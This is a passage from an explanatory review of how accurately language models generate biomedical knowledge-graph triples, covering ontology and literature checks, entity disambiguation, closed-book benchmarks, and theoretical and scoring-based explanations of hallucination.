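All six terms in the three sample disease–drug records are real, and exact matching would accept them, but all three triples are false. Carbamazepine is a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, zidovudine (AZT) is an HIV drug, and fluoxetine (Prozac) is an antidepressant. Correcting the identifiers would produce "CHEBI:3387, treats, DOID:1612", a well-formed edge for the false claim that carbamazepine treats breast cancer. Three samples are too few to estimate the dataset's error rate, but they show that a high match rate for terms doesn't mean the relations between them are correct.

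Hamed and colleagues recognised that ontologies could verify only the terms, so they checked the pairs against PubMed. They counted a pair as verified if both terms appeared in the same abstract at least once. This table gives the share of pairs verified in each period, with the average number of abstracts per pair in brackets:

| Pair | 2009–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease–drug | 86% (31) | 88% (56) | 90% (107) |
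| Disease–gene | 83% (90) | 83% (83) | 89% (214) |
| Disease–symptom | 49% (9) | 53% (14) | 62% (31) |
| Genetic process–gene | 23% | 83% | 89% |

Two terms can easily share an abstract by chance. Suppose a collection has 300,000 abstracts (those in the study had about 250,000 to 650,000), of which 6,000 mention breast cancer and 150 mention carbamazepine. If the mentions are independent, the expected number of abstracts with both is 6,000 × 150 / 300,000 = 3, and the probability of at least one is about 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%. So a rate of 90% is hard to interpret without a control, such as the same check on randomly shuffled diseases and drugs.

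Related terms can also appear together for a reason other than the proposed relation. An abstract might mention carbamazepine and breast cancer because carbamazepine lowers blood levels of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. Another might mention zidovudine and asthma because it describes asthma in people with HIV, which zidovudine treats.

The check also counts negative results as support for a pair. Hamed and colleagues found a single abstract for lapatinib and non-small-cell lung cancer, and they describe the pair as proven correct. They add that US regulators approved lapatinib for breast cancer, but that approval is not evidence about lung cancer. In a trial that Helen Ross and colleagues published in 2010, very few lung tumours shrank on lapatinib alone, yet the check would count a report of that trial as support for the pair.

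Low counts are also an unreliable sign of error. The study found very weak coverage for losartan and hypertensive heart disease, though losartan is an established treatment for high blood pressure.

The literature check may largely measure whether terms have standard names. If matches are independent, both terms match their ontologies in 98% × 91% ≈ 89% of disease–drug pairs and 99% × 61% ≈ 60% of disease–symptom pairs. The final literature figures are similar, at 90% and 62%. This could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if a pair passed whenever both its terms had standard names.

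The results of a consistency test fit this explanation. Hamed and colleagues had four versions of GPT-4 write about 5,000 imitation abstracts each and searched them for the original pairs. Depending on the version, they found 2–29% of the symptom pairs, 0.4–14% of the drug pairs and 0–4% of the gene pairs. Symptom pairs had done worst in PubMed but did best here, perhaps because ChatGPT's abstracts use the same everyday phrases as its pairs. The overlap shows that the models repeat themselves to some extent, but it doesn't show that the pairs are true.

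Coverage rose over time for most types of pair, which Hamed and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of what ChatGPT learned in training. More papers in the later collections would also raise coverage. In the last two periods, the genetic process–gene figures are identical to the disease–gene figures to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

### Choosing an entry by vote

In a follow-up, *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, Hamed and Rocha (2026) replace exact matching of symptoms with a search and a vote. Software converts every Symptom Ontology term into a vector and retrieves the 30 terms nearest to a generated symptom. Seven language models each pick the term closest in meaning from those 30, and the term with the most votes becomes the match. This method can match "sad mood" to "depression" even if the ontology doesn't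 list them as synonyms.

The procedure found an entry for all 10,000 symptoms in the test. A majority of the seven models agreed on 76.85% of them, and two or three models agreed on the other 23.15%. Hamed and Rocha conclude that the method reduced hallucination to zero in this case. It does prevent models from inventing ontology terms, because they choose from a list of real ones. But all seven models can still choose the same unsuitable entry, especially if the right one is missing from the ontology or from the 30 candidates. Because the method matches every symptom, it also matches any that have no equivalent in the ontology. Allowing the models to answer "none of these" would leave more symptoms unmatched but would probably reduce the number of wrong matches.

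Hamed and Rocha describe the identifiers in their sample records as unvalidated placeholders. They also warn that co-occurrence does not indicate causality and can lead users to overestimate weak associations.

### Disambiguating names during construction

In a recursive search, matching terms after generation cannot fix some errors. If a model names "cold" as a trigger of asthma and software then asks for facts about "cold", the answers may concern the infection or the temperature, and merging synonyms later cannot separate them. GPTKB 2.0, the general graph built from GPT-5.1, addresses this by determining what each name refers to before using it as a subject. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes the method, which gives every entity its own identifier, a label, a short description and a list of aliases.

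For the triple "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich", which describes a French actor, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, first decides whether "Munich" is an entity or a plain value such as a date. Its input includes the whole triple because the same string can be either. For example, "01099" is a postcode in one triple and a band in another. Software then retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names, and GPT-5-mini uses their descriptions to pick one, declare the object new or abstain. If the only existing Munich is described as "the capital of the German state of Bavaria", the model should declare a new entity, since an actor's notable work is not a city.

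GPT-5.1 next writes a description of the new entity, here a 2005 film, and GPT-5-mini compares it with existing entities of exactly the same name. This second check is for names that many entities share. The graph has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", for example, but the list of candidates holds only five. In a version without the check, 5 of 100 new entities were wrongly merged with existing ones. When the film later becomes a subject, its description goes into the prompt so that the model writes about the film rather than the city.

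Processing many names at once can also create duplicate nodes. If "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" first appear in the same batch, neither can be a candidate for the other, and the graph gets two nodes for one city. The software therefore holds back similar new names until it has processed the first. Relations and classes go through a simpler process with only one round of matching.

The full run took 70 days and cost $6,992. It reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, including about 132,000 that share a name with at least one other. In manual checks of 100 cases each, 98% of merges between identical names and 91% of merges between different names were correct. All 100 pairs of separate entities with the same name were distinct, and 95 of 100 entities had no duplicate among their closest neighbours. Merging was less accurate for relations, at 89%, and for classes, at 87%.

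How a knowledge graph identifies entities affects which facts it appears to contain. If GPTKB 2.0 used names alone as identifiers, it would list 365 entities as members of the Eurozone. It lists 30, which is closer to the real 21, and some of the excess comes from counting countries and their governments separately. Identification also affects whether anyone can judge a triple. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0* that an automatic judge with web search rated 92.8% of 1,000 triples true when it was given a description of the subject, but 80% when it was not.

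GPTKB 2.0 still has 207,633 relations, partly because the model puts extra information into their names. In "Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km", for example, the relation name includes the second city. A medical equivalent would be "treatsInChildren", which no ontology is likely to permit, and replacing it with "treats" would lose the restriction to children. GPTKB 2.0 also uses internal identifiers, so anyone who built a medical version would still have to link its entities to ChEBI or SNOMED CT before combining it with other graphs.

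The same method did less well on narrow topics with smaller open models. In Giordano and colleagues' tests of GPTKB Studio, 78% of merges were correct, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. Most errors joined related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and Shamash, a particular sun god. A cautious setting, which limits possible merges to very similar names, raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87% but left 1,104 entities for ancient Babylon, many of them duplicates, instead of 662.

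In a medical graph, a wrong merge is usually worse than a duplicate, which only splits an entity's facts across entries. Merging salbutamol with salmeterol, a related drug that acts too slowly to stop an asthma attack, would record salmeterol as a reliever. It is therefore better to start with cautious matching. The synonym lists in ChEBI or the UMLS can then remove many of the remaining duplicates.

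## How often generated facts are correct

The relation in a triple can be false even when both terms match an ontology, as with carbamazepine and breast cancer. Researchers use closed-book tests to measure how often models get the relation right. In these tests, a model answers questions about published facts without any source text.

In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) introduced an early benchmark, BioLAMA. They turned 49,000 triples from the UMLS, Wikidata and a toxicology database into sentences with the object missing, such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as". The best of three small models gave a correct object as its first answer in 7.28% of cases and among its first five in 18.51%. A program that always gave the most common object for each relation would have averaged about 9% on first answers. The model behaved similarly, listing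 headache or pain as a symptom of several quite different tumours.

### Naming the fungus that makes a compound

Two years later, in *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) had experts check the output of eleven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They randomly picked ten compounds that fungi produce from 246 compound–fungus pairs in Wikidata. Five of them have antibiotic activity. Published papers linked the ten compounds to fungi in 23 pairs, so the training data of any model trained on PubMed probably contained the answers.

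Each model completed eleven sentences about each compound, such as "Myriocin is produced by the fungus" and "Myriocin is isolated from", giving 110 answers per model and 1,210 in all. Two reviewers, one with a PhD in microbiology and chemistry and the other in biochemical pharmacology, labelled the answers independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They first removed the 46% of answers that were ungrammatical, incoherent or off topic, a step that non-experts could do. They then recorded whether each remaining answer named a correct fungus and whether everything else in it was true.

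| Model | Named a fungus | Named a correct fungus | Whole answer correct | Share of named fungi that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 56 | 48 | 73% |
| ChatGPT | 101 | 49 | 35 | 49% |
| BioGPT-large | 74 | 44 | 18 | 59% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62 | 31 | 14 | 50% |
| GPT-3 | 56 | 26 | 15 | 46% |
| BioGPT | 57 | 15 | 10 | 26% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49 | 14 | 8 | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36 | 7 | 2 | 19% |
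| GPT-neo | 28 | 4 | 2 | 14% |
| Bloom | 12 | 3 | 2 | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column, calculated from the counts, is closest to precision because an answer that names no fungus proposes no triple. GPT-4 scored 73% on this measure, compared with 51% (56 out of 110) when answers without a fungus are included. ChatGPT named a fungus more often, but it named 52 wrong fungi, compared with 21 for GPT-4.

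BioGPT-large has 1.5 billion parameters, about four times as many as BioGPT, and was trained on the same PubMed abstracts. It named a correct fungus almost three times as often as BioGPT. It also did better than GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B, which are far larger but not specialised in biomedicine.

### Why the two scores differ

The models answered in sentences that could contain more than one claim. An answer that named the right fungus often gave the wrong year of discovery, discoverer or chemical class, so it counted as a correct fungus but not as a correct answer. Software that stores only the compound, the relation and the fungus would discard those errors, so GPT-4's figure of 56 for correct fungi is more relevant to building a graph. For a curator who also keeps the sentence to explain the triple, the more relevant figure is the 48 for correct answers.

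The gap was only eight answers for GPT-4 but 26 for BioGPT-large, the widest of any model. Wysocka and colleagues credit BioGPT-large with leaving out uncertain details, such as the discoverer's name, but this is hard to reconcile with the size of its gap.

The paper's account of GPT-4 is also inconsistent. It says that GPT-4 gave either a correct fungus or no answer, but by the paper's own count, 21 of the 77 fungi GPT-4 named were wrong. The paper also reports that GPT-4 hallucinated in about 56% of its outputs. That figure is probably the share of answers that were not wholly correct (62 of 110). If so, it includes answers with no false claim, such as some of the 15 in which GPT-4 asked for more context or pointed out that the question was incomplete. The paper defines a hallucination more narrowly, as an answer that passes the first step and then fails the fact check. GPT-4 passed the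 first step 87 times and was wholly correct 48 times, so by that definition it hallucinated 39 times, or in 35% of its answers.

Expert reviewers also miss errors. In a separate part of the study, the models had to describe each compound. The reviewers accepted a ChatGPT answer that said myriocin was first isolated in 1994, although researchers had reported isolating it in 1972.

### Prompt wording and the small sample

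The models sometimes responded differently to "produced by fungi" and "isolated from fungi", although the two wordings call for much the same fact. BioGPT-large named a correct fungus for six of the ten compounds with its best single prompt, and for nine with the best of the eleven prompts for each compound. The second method is not usable in practice, because picking the best prompt for a compound requires knowing the answer.

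Mentioning fungi in the prompt generally helped, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the least sensitive to wording. However, they could still fail to use the hint. For example, GPT-4 described ergosterol, a component of fungal cell membranes, in response to all eleven prompts but never named a fungus that makes it.

Prompt wording also affected how often BioGPT described the compounds correctly, but most of the additional correct answers were vague. When the prompt was only the compound's name or the name followed by "is", as in "Alternariol is", BioGPT was right in 1 of 20 cases across the ten compounds. When the prompt added "a compound" or "a substance", it was right in 7 of 20, but only two of those seven answers were specific. A typical vague answer was that alternariol has a wide range of biological activities, which is true of thousands of compounds. A model can raise its precision by making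 less specific claims, but triples like "alternariol, has, biological activity" would be almost useless in a knowledge graph, even though they are accurate.

Ten compounds are a very small sample. GPT-4 was asked about each one eleven times, but the 110 answers are closer to ten observations than to 110, because whether an answer was right depended mostly on the compound. GPT-4 was right every time for four of the compounds, which accounts for 44 of its 56 correct answers. It named no fungus for ergosterol. For the other five compounds it named 33 fungi, of which 12 were correct.

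On their best prompts, GPT-4, ChatGPT and BioGPT-large each named a correct fungus for six of the ten compounds. The standard 95% confidence interval for that result is 31% to 83%, which is too wide to rank the three models. The table of best prompts also wrongly lists ChatGPT as giving only one wholly correct answer out of ten on its best prompt. ChatGPT gave 35 correct answers across eleven prompts, so at least one prompt must have produced four or more.

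The test also cannot measure how often a model would invent a fungal source for a synthetic drug such as salbutamol, because all ten compounds in the sample come from fungi.

### Judging statements as true or false

In tests with thousands of facts, the model is usually asked to judge a finished statement, because software can mark the answers. *Reliable and Diverse Evaluation of LLM Medical Knowledge Mastery* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with triples from two sources. The first, MedLAMA, covers 19 relations from the UMLS, and the paper uses 17 of them. The second, DiseK, covers the symptoms, affected sites, drugs and operations for 1,000 common diseases.

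They wrote each triple in eight ways by combining three changes, each of which can be on or off (2³ = 8). For "salbutamol may treat asthma", the changes work like this:

| Change | Statement | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Salbutamol may treat asthma | True |
| Turn the relation round | Asthma may be treated by salbutamol | True |
| Apply it to a patient | If a patient takes salbutamol, it can treat their asthma | True |
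| Negate it | Salbutamol is not able to treat asthma | False |

Another language model then reworded the statements. For every true triple, Zhou and colleagues also made a false one by swapping in a random object that the source does not link to the subject. Guessing would therefore score 50%. They tested twelve models, five of which appear here:

| Model | MedLAMA, one wording | MedLAMA, eight wordings | DiseK, one wording | DiseK, eight wordings |
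|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.6% | 76.9% | 79.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.1% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.0% | 63.8% | 70.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 53.1% | 61.7% | 52.8% |

GPT-4o was tested on only 200 triples from each source to save money. On MedLAMA, it scored less than four points above GPT-3.5-turbo when each fact was tested with one wording, but more than fifteen points above it with eight. Negated statements lowered scores the most, and the weaker models often gave contradictory answers about the same fact.

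Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have not fully mastered medical knowledge, but models lose some marks because of flaws in the test. One DiseK template turns "Y is a common symptom of X" into "if a patient has symptoms of Y, they are very likely to have X". This does not follow, because a cough is a common symptom of lung cancer but most people with a cough do not have lung cancer. Similarly, a MedLAMA template turns "X may treat Y" into the advice that a patient with Y should take X. A model that correctly rejects such statements is marked wrong, so the scores with one wording are probably the better measure of a model's factual knowledge.

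Accuracy on a test like this is also a poor predictor of precision in a realistic batch of candidates, where most may be false. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true triples and rejects 80% of false ones. If half the candidates are true, 80% of the triples it accepts are correct. If only 100 out of 1,000 are true, it accepts 80 true triples and 180 false ones, and precision falls to 31%.

### Newer models on PrimeKG triples

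*MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested 15 models on the mental-health part of PrimeKG. In one task, the models judged whether 4,000 statements were correct. Half were triples from the graph, and half were copies with one term replaced. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 63.5%, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 63.4%. The same models correctly identified a term's type, such as drug or disease, about 98% of the time.

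The five GPT models all scored between 62.5% and 64.4%, and this apparent lack of progress over a year and a half may be due more to the labels than to the models. The "false" statements were only triples missing from the graph, and no expert checked them. Such similar scores would be expected if the answer key, rather than what the models had learned, set the limit. Having to reply with a single letter may also have lowered the models' scores.

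Another task was to decide whether a drug was an approved treatment for a disorder, an off-label treatment, contraindicated or none of these. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 58.6%, and GPT-4o scored 53.6%. Contraindications were by far the hardest relation across the benchmark.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, found the same weakness in small open models. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,800 PrimeKG facts. For each fact, the model had to pick the true disease from a list that also contained four random ones, so guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on approved uses rose by 18.3 percentage points from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points and stayed close to chance. The gap remained when they used more similar diseases as the wrong options and added models from two other families.

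Rayeed and colleagues blame the training text, which mentions contraindications less often than uses. Precision on one relation does not reliably predict precision on another. A model that reliably states that salbutamol treats asthma may still be wrong about whether asthma is a contraindication for propranolol, and that mistake could do more harm.

Accuracy depends on a fact's age as well as its type. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on questions about replaced versions of guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on questions about the current versions. Curators mostly want current recommendations, which models get right more often, but they could not rely on such a model to record what doctors recommended before a guideline changed.

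### Answering from memory or by querying a graph

A model can also look a fact up instead of recalling it. Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, compared the two methods. They wrote 150 questions about drugs, genes and the brain: 50 that needed one triple, 70 that needed a chain of several, and 30 that required broader reasoning. Five models answered from memory, then answered again by writing a database query that software ran on a graph. Averaged over all 150 questions, the results were:

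| Model | Hallucination rate from memory | Exactly right from memory | Exactly right by query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7% | 84% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen | 18% | 63% | 63% |
| BioGPT | 30% | 52% | 56% |

Querying the graph helped GPT-5.1 most, particularly on chains of triples, where its score rose from 80% to 88%. Llama 3 and Qwen each scored two points lower on the reasoning questions when they used the graph. GPT-5.1's queries returned the right result 91% of the time, compared with 63% for BioGPT's. Since 89% of BioGPT's queries were valid, many ran without an error but returned the wrong facts.

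The study's design favours the graph because Sarabadani and colleagues defined the correct answer as whatever a correct query returns, and counted any claim missing from the graph as a hallucination, even if it was true. They conclude that using the graph reduced hallucination in every model, but they report hallucination rates only for answers the models gave from memory.

Some of the percentages also can't be simple shares of the questions. The paper reports that GPT-5.1 got 95% of the 50 single-triple questions right by query, but 47 correct answers would be 94% and 48 would be 96%. Averaging over several runs could explain this, though the paper describes no repeated runs. BioGPT's results are surprising too, because it was trained on PubMed abstracts, which contain hardly any database queries. The models' ranking is plausible, but the exact differences between their scores deserve little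 weight.

Querying cannot replace generation for extending a graph, because a query returns only what the graph already contains.

### What has improved

Scores on multiple-choice questions have risen sharply. *LG-Bench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,200 questions drawn from recent papers in medicine, biology and chemistry. GPT-5, from August 2025, answered 91% correctly. BioMedLM, a biomedical model from 2022 with 2.7 billion parameters, answered 24% correctly, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose with model size, from 38% at 0.5 billion parameters to 86% at 72 billion.

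These scores are not estimates of precision, because a multiple-choice test includes the right answer among the options, while a model generating a triple has to produce it unaided. A language model also wrote the questions, and three others screened them before experts reviewed them. The screening may have removed some questions that models find hard.

Sun and colleagues also tried to measure whether a model's correct answers cluster by topic. They linked related questions, then calculated a score that weights each correct answer by the model's accuracy on that question and those linked to it. GPT-5 scored 83.1%. With its overall accuracy of 91% and errors spread evenly across topics, it would score about 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 82.8%, so the score shows almost no clustering. Each question was linked to nearly 600 others on average, which may have hidden smaller weak spots like the five compounds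 that GPT-4 struggled with.

Specialist training no longer gives the advantage that BioGPT-large had in 2023. In *MHGraphBench*, four biomedical models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about 50% on true-or-false statements, no better than guessing. Overall, all four ranked below the GPT models and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Size probably explains part of the gap in ranking, since Qwen2.5-32B has about four times as many parameters as the largest of them.

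The best evidence that generation itself has improved comes from outside medicine. An automatic judge rated 92.8% of the triples sampled from GPTKB 2.0 as true. Because that graph covers general knowledge and its model chose which facts to state, the figure may not apply to questions such as which fungus makes chloromonilicin.

Nobody appears to have repeated the fungus test, or a comparable expert check of generated biomedical triples, on a model released in 2026. The newest model in the closed-book tests above, GPT-5.2, dates from the end of 2025. A repeat would mainly require experts' time, since the original questions and data are public. It would need several hundred compounds to separate the leading models. These would need to include some that no fungus makes, so that the right response is sometimes to name nothing.

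## Why models produce plausible false triples

When Wysocka and colleagues gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence about the organism that makes myriocin, the model completed it with "Streptomyces myriocin". Streptomyces is a real genus of bacteria, but the second word is the compound's name from the prompt. The result looks enough like a Latin species name that a non-specialist might accept it. GPT-3 built the organism's name from the compound's name in 39% of its incorrect answers.

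Models repeat some false claims from their training text, but a model trained only on true statements would also produce false ones.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often certain models state falsehoods. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, meaning ones that can't be inferred from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

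The proof uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the statements in a training set occur only once, about 20% of further true statements from the same sources would be new to the model.

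Kalai and Vempala consider calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A text generator is calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average. Such a model writes unseen statements about 20% of the time, because they occur that often in real text. It cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the unseen statements it writes are false.

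With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is:

g(H) ≥ M − Mis(g, p) − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Suppose a million documents each state one fact about which drug treats which disease. Of these documents, 200,000 state a fact that appears in no other document, and the other 800,000 cover 40,000 facts, each stated in 20 documents.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g(H) | Probability that a statement from the model is false, where g is the model's distribution over statements and H is the set of plausible false ones | to be found |
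| M | Monofact rate: the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by n | 0.20 |
| Mis(g, p) | Miscalibration, from 0 to 1: how far g is from p, the distribution of statements in the source text, after averaging p over groups of statements that the model finds about equally probable | 0.02 |
| s | Sparsity: there are at most e⁻ˢ true statements for every false one | e⁻ˢ = 1/100,000 |
| δ | Largest probability that the bound fails | 0.01 |
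| n | Number of training documents | 1,000,000 |

The bound is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.006 = 0.171, so at least 17% of the statements this model generates are false.

The 20% is a share of all statements in the training set, including repeats. In the example, facts that occur once make up 83% of the 240,000 distinct facts. If they made up only 20% of the distinct facts, there would be 48,000 of them, the monofact rate would be 4.8%, and the bound would fall to about 2%.

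Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound could not be much higher in general. They describe an artificial algorithm that, in this example, repeats a random known fact 80% of the time and writes a random unseen statement the other 20%. This algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of what it writes is false.

### Objections to the bound

Kalai and Vempala make the model's task easier than it really is by assuming that the world doesn't change, every training statement is true, and each document contains at most one fact. They also assume regularity, which means that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text.

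The regularity assumption, that no unseen statement is much more likely than average to be true, fits medicine poorly. Terbutaline activates the same receptor as salbutamol, so "terbutaline, treats, asthma" is a much better guess than the same triple with a random drug. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that the original assumptions leave almost no probability for unseen statements that are true. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected ratio of true to false statements among the frontier statements a model generates is then between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this ranges from one true statement for every nine false ones to equal numbers of each. Patterns in biology therefore help a model guess better,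 but many of its guesses will still be false.

The bound also becomes much weaker without the part of regularity that concerns frequency, because its third term is then multiplied by n. In the example, this raises the term from 0.003 to 3,000 and pushes the lower bound far below zero, which makes it uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) makes the same point about large training sets in general.

The third term is also a problem for narrow relations. If type rules leave only 1,000 plausible false triples for every true one, the term equals 0.3, which is more than the monofact rate in the example.

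Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and drew only qualitative conclusions, because the weights of the monofact rate and miscalibration varied so much between models and datasets. To apply the bound to a medical graph, researchers would also need the monofact rate of medical facts in the training text, which the developers of the main commercial models do not publish. The 17% therefore illustrates how the bound works and is not a forecast for generated triples.

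The bound does not explain errors on facts that occur many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that invented references to published papers probably have another cause, such as limited model capacity, because most real references appear in several places. Errors in the fungus test probably have another cause too, since Wysocka and colleagues chose relations that multiple PubMed publications describe.

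### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know", which is closer to how researchers ask for triples. The new bound is weak unless the training set is large. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be asked birthday questions with 364 possible wrong answers each, after training on data in which 20% of the examples are about a person who appears in no other example. The model must then be wrong at least 8% of the time if it had a million training examples, and at least 18% if it had a hundred million.

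They also proved a more general result that does not require facts to be arbitrary. It relies on a test that sorts an equal mix of valid statements and random errors by accepting any statement to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold. The share of false statements the model generates is at least about twice the share of the mix that the test sorts wrongly, minus a term for miscalibration and another that is small when possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements. If both terms are small and the test sorts 10% of the mix wrongly, at least about 20% of the statements the model generates would be false.

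These results concern base models, which are trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues stress that other systems need not hallucinate. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false answers, so the bounds alone cannot explain why finished products still give them.

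Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability q of being right, it scores q points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher whenever q is above 0.

They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score of a guess is then:

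q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2, which would match a threshold of two thirds.

| Probability of being right | Abstain | Guess, no penalty | Guess, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

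Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions about drugs without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets six right and scores 76. The second model ranks higher on a leaderboard, but it would add 24 false triples to a graph, while the first would add none.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *Nature* published a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

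The 2025 paper supports this plausible argument with proofs and a review of benchmarks, but not with an experiment that trains similar models under different marking schemes. In its summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They affect models through developers, who choose and train models to score well.

Users can prompt a model to show the same caution, but it may not comply. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

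When a model withholds doubtful triples, curators also lose true ones. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model was wrong 25% of the time, and reducing that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. If the model had proposed 100 triples, only 36 of the 75 true ones would remain. A calibrated model can still be bad at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For instance, if it gives every triple 75% confidence and three quarters are true, it is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold will remove the false triples without removing the true ones too.

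### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, 2025) introduced a test that scores models partly on whether they abstain. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including health. According to the launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

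The current version is described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not what share of all its answers are false. Two of the firm's posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), gave the rates below. The last column shows the precision each model would have if it answered 70% of questions correctly and gave no partial answers. The 70% is illustrative, since the models' real accuracies differ.

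| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Precision at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 98% |

Settings affect the rate as well. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium effort.

A model can lead the test overall and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of only 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions. A curator would need both the accuracy and the hallucination rate to estimate how many false triples a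 model will produce.

The hallucination rates cover all six domains together. Artificial Analysis compares models on health questions, but it uses net scores normalised against the other models, which cannot be converted into a hallucination rate for health. The rate for health might differ considerably from the overall rate, since the other domains include law, business and software engineering.

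*When helpfulness backfires* found a related weakness in models, which do not reliably refuse illogical requests about drugs even when they have the information to recognise the mistake. The unfinished sentence "Salbutamol is produced by the fungus" similarly contains a false premise.

### Common names and similar names

How benchmarks are scored may explain why a model guesses, but not which answer it guesses. Word frequency partly explains the choice. In the fungus test, BioGPT named a fungus in 57 answers. It named Aspergillus in 45 of them and was right in only 11 of those. It named other fungi in the remaining 12 and was right in four.

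If a model has learned little about a compound, the compound's name hardly changes the model's predictions, so the most probable word after "is produced by the fungus" is the fungus that appears most often in such sentences. Wysocka and colleagues found almost 60,000 PubMed references to Aspergillus, a fungus common in homes and hospitals, and about 6,000 to ergosterol, the most cited of the ten compounds.

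The study's settings probably exaggerated this pattern. BioGPT ran at a temperature of 0, so if Aspergillus had a probability of 20% and no other fungus had more than 10%, the model would output Aspergillus every time.

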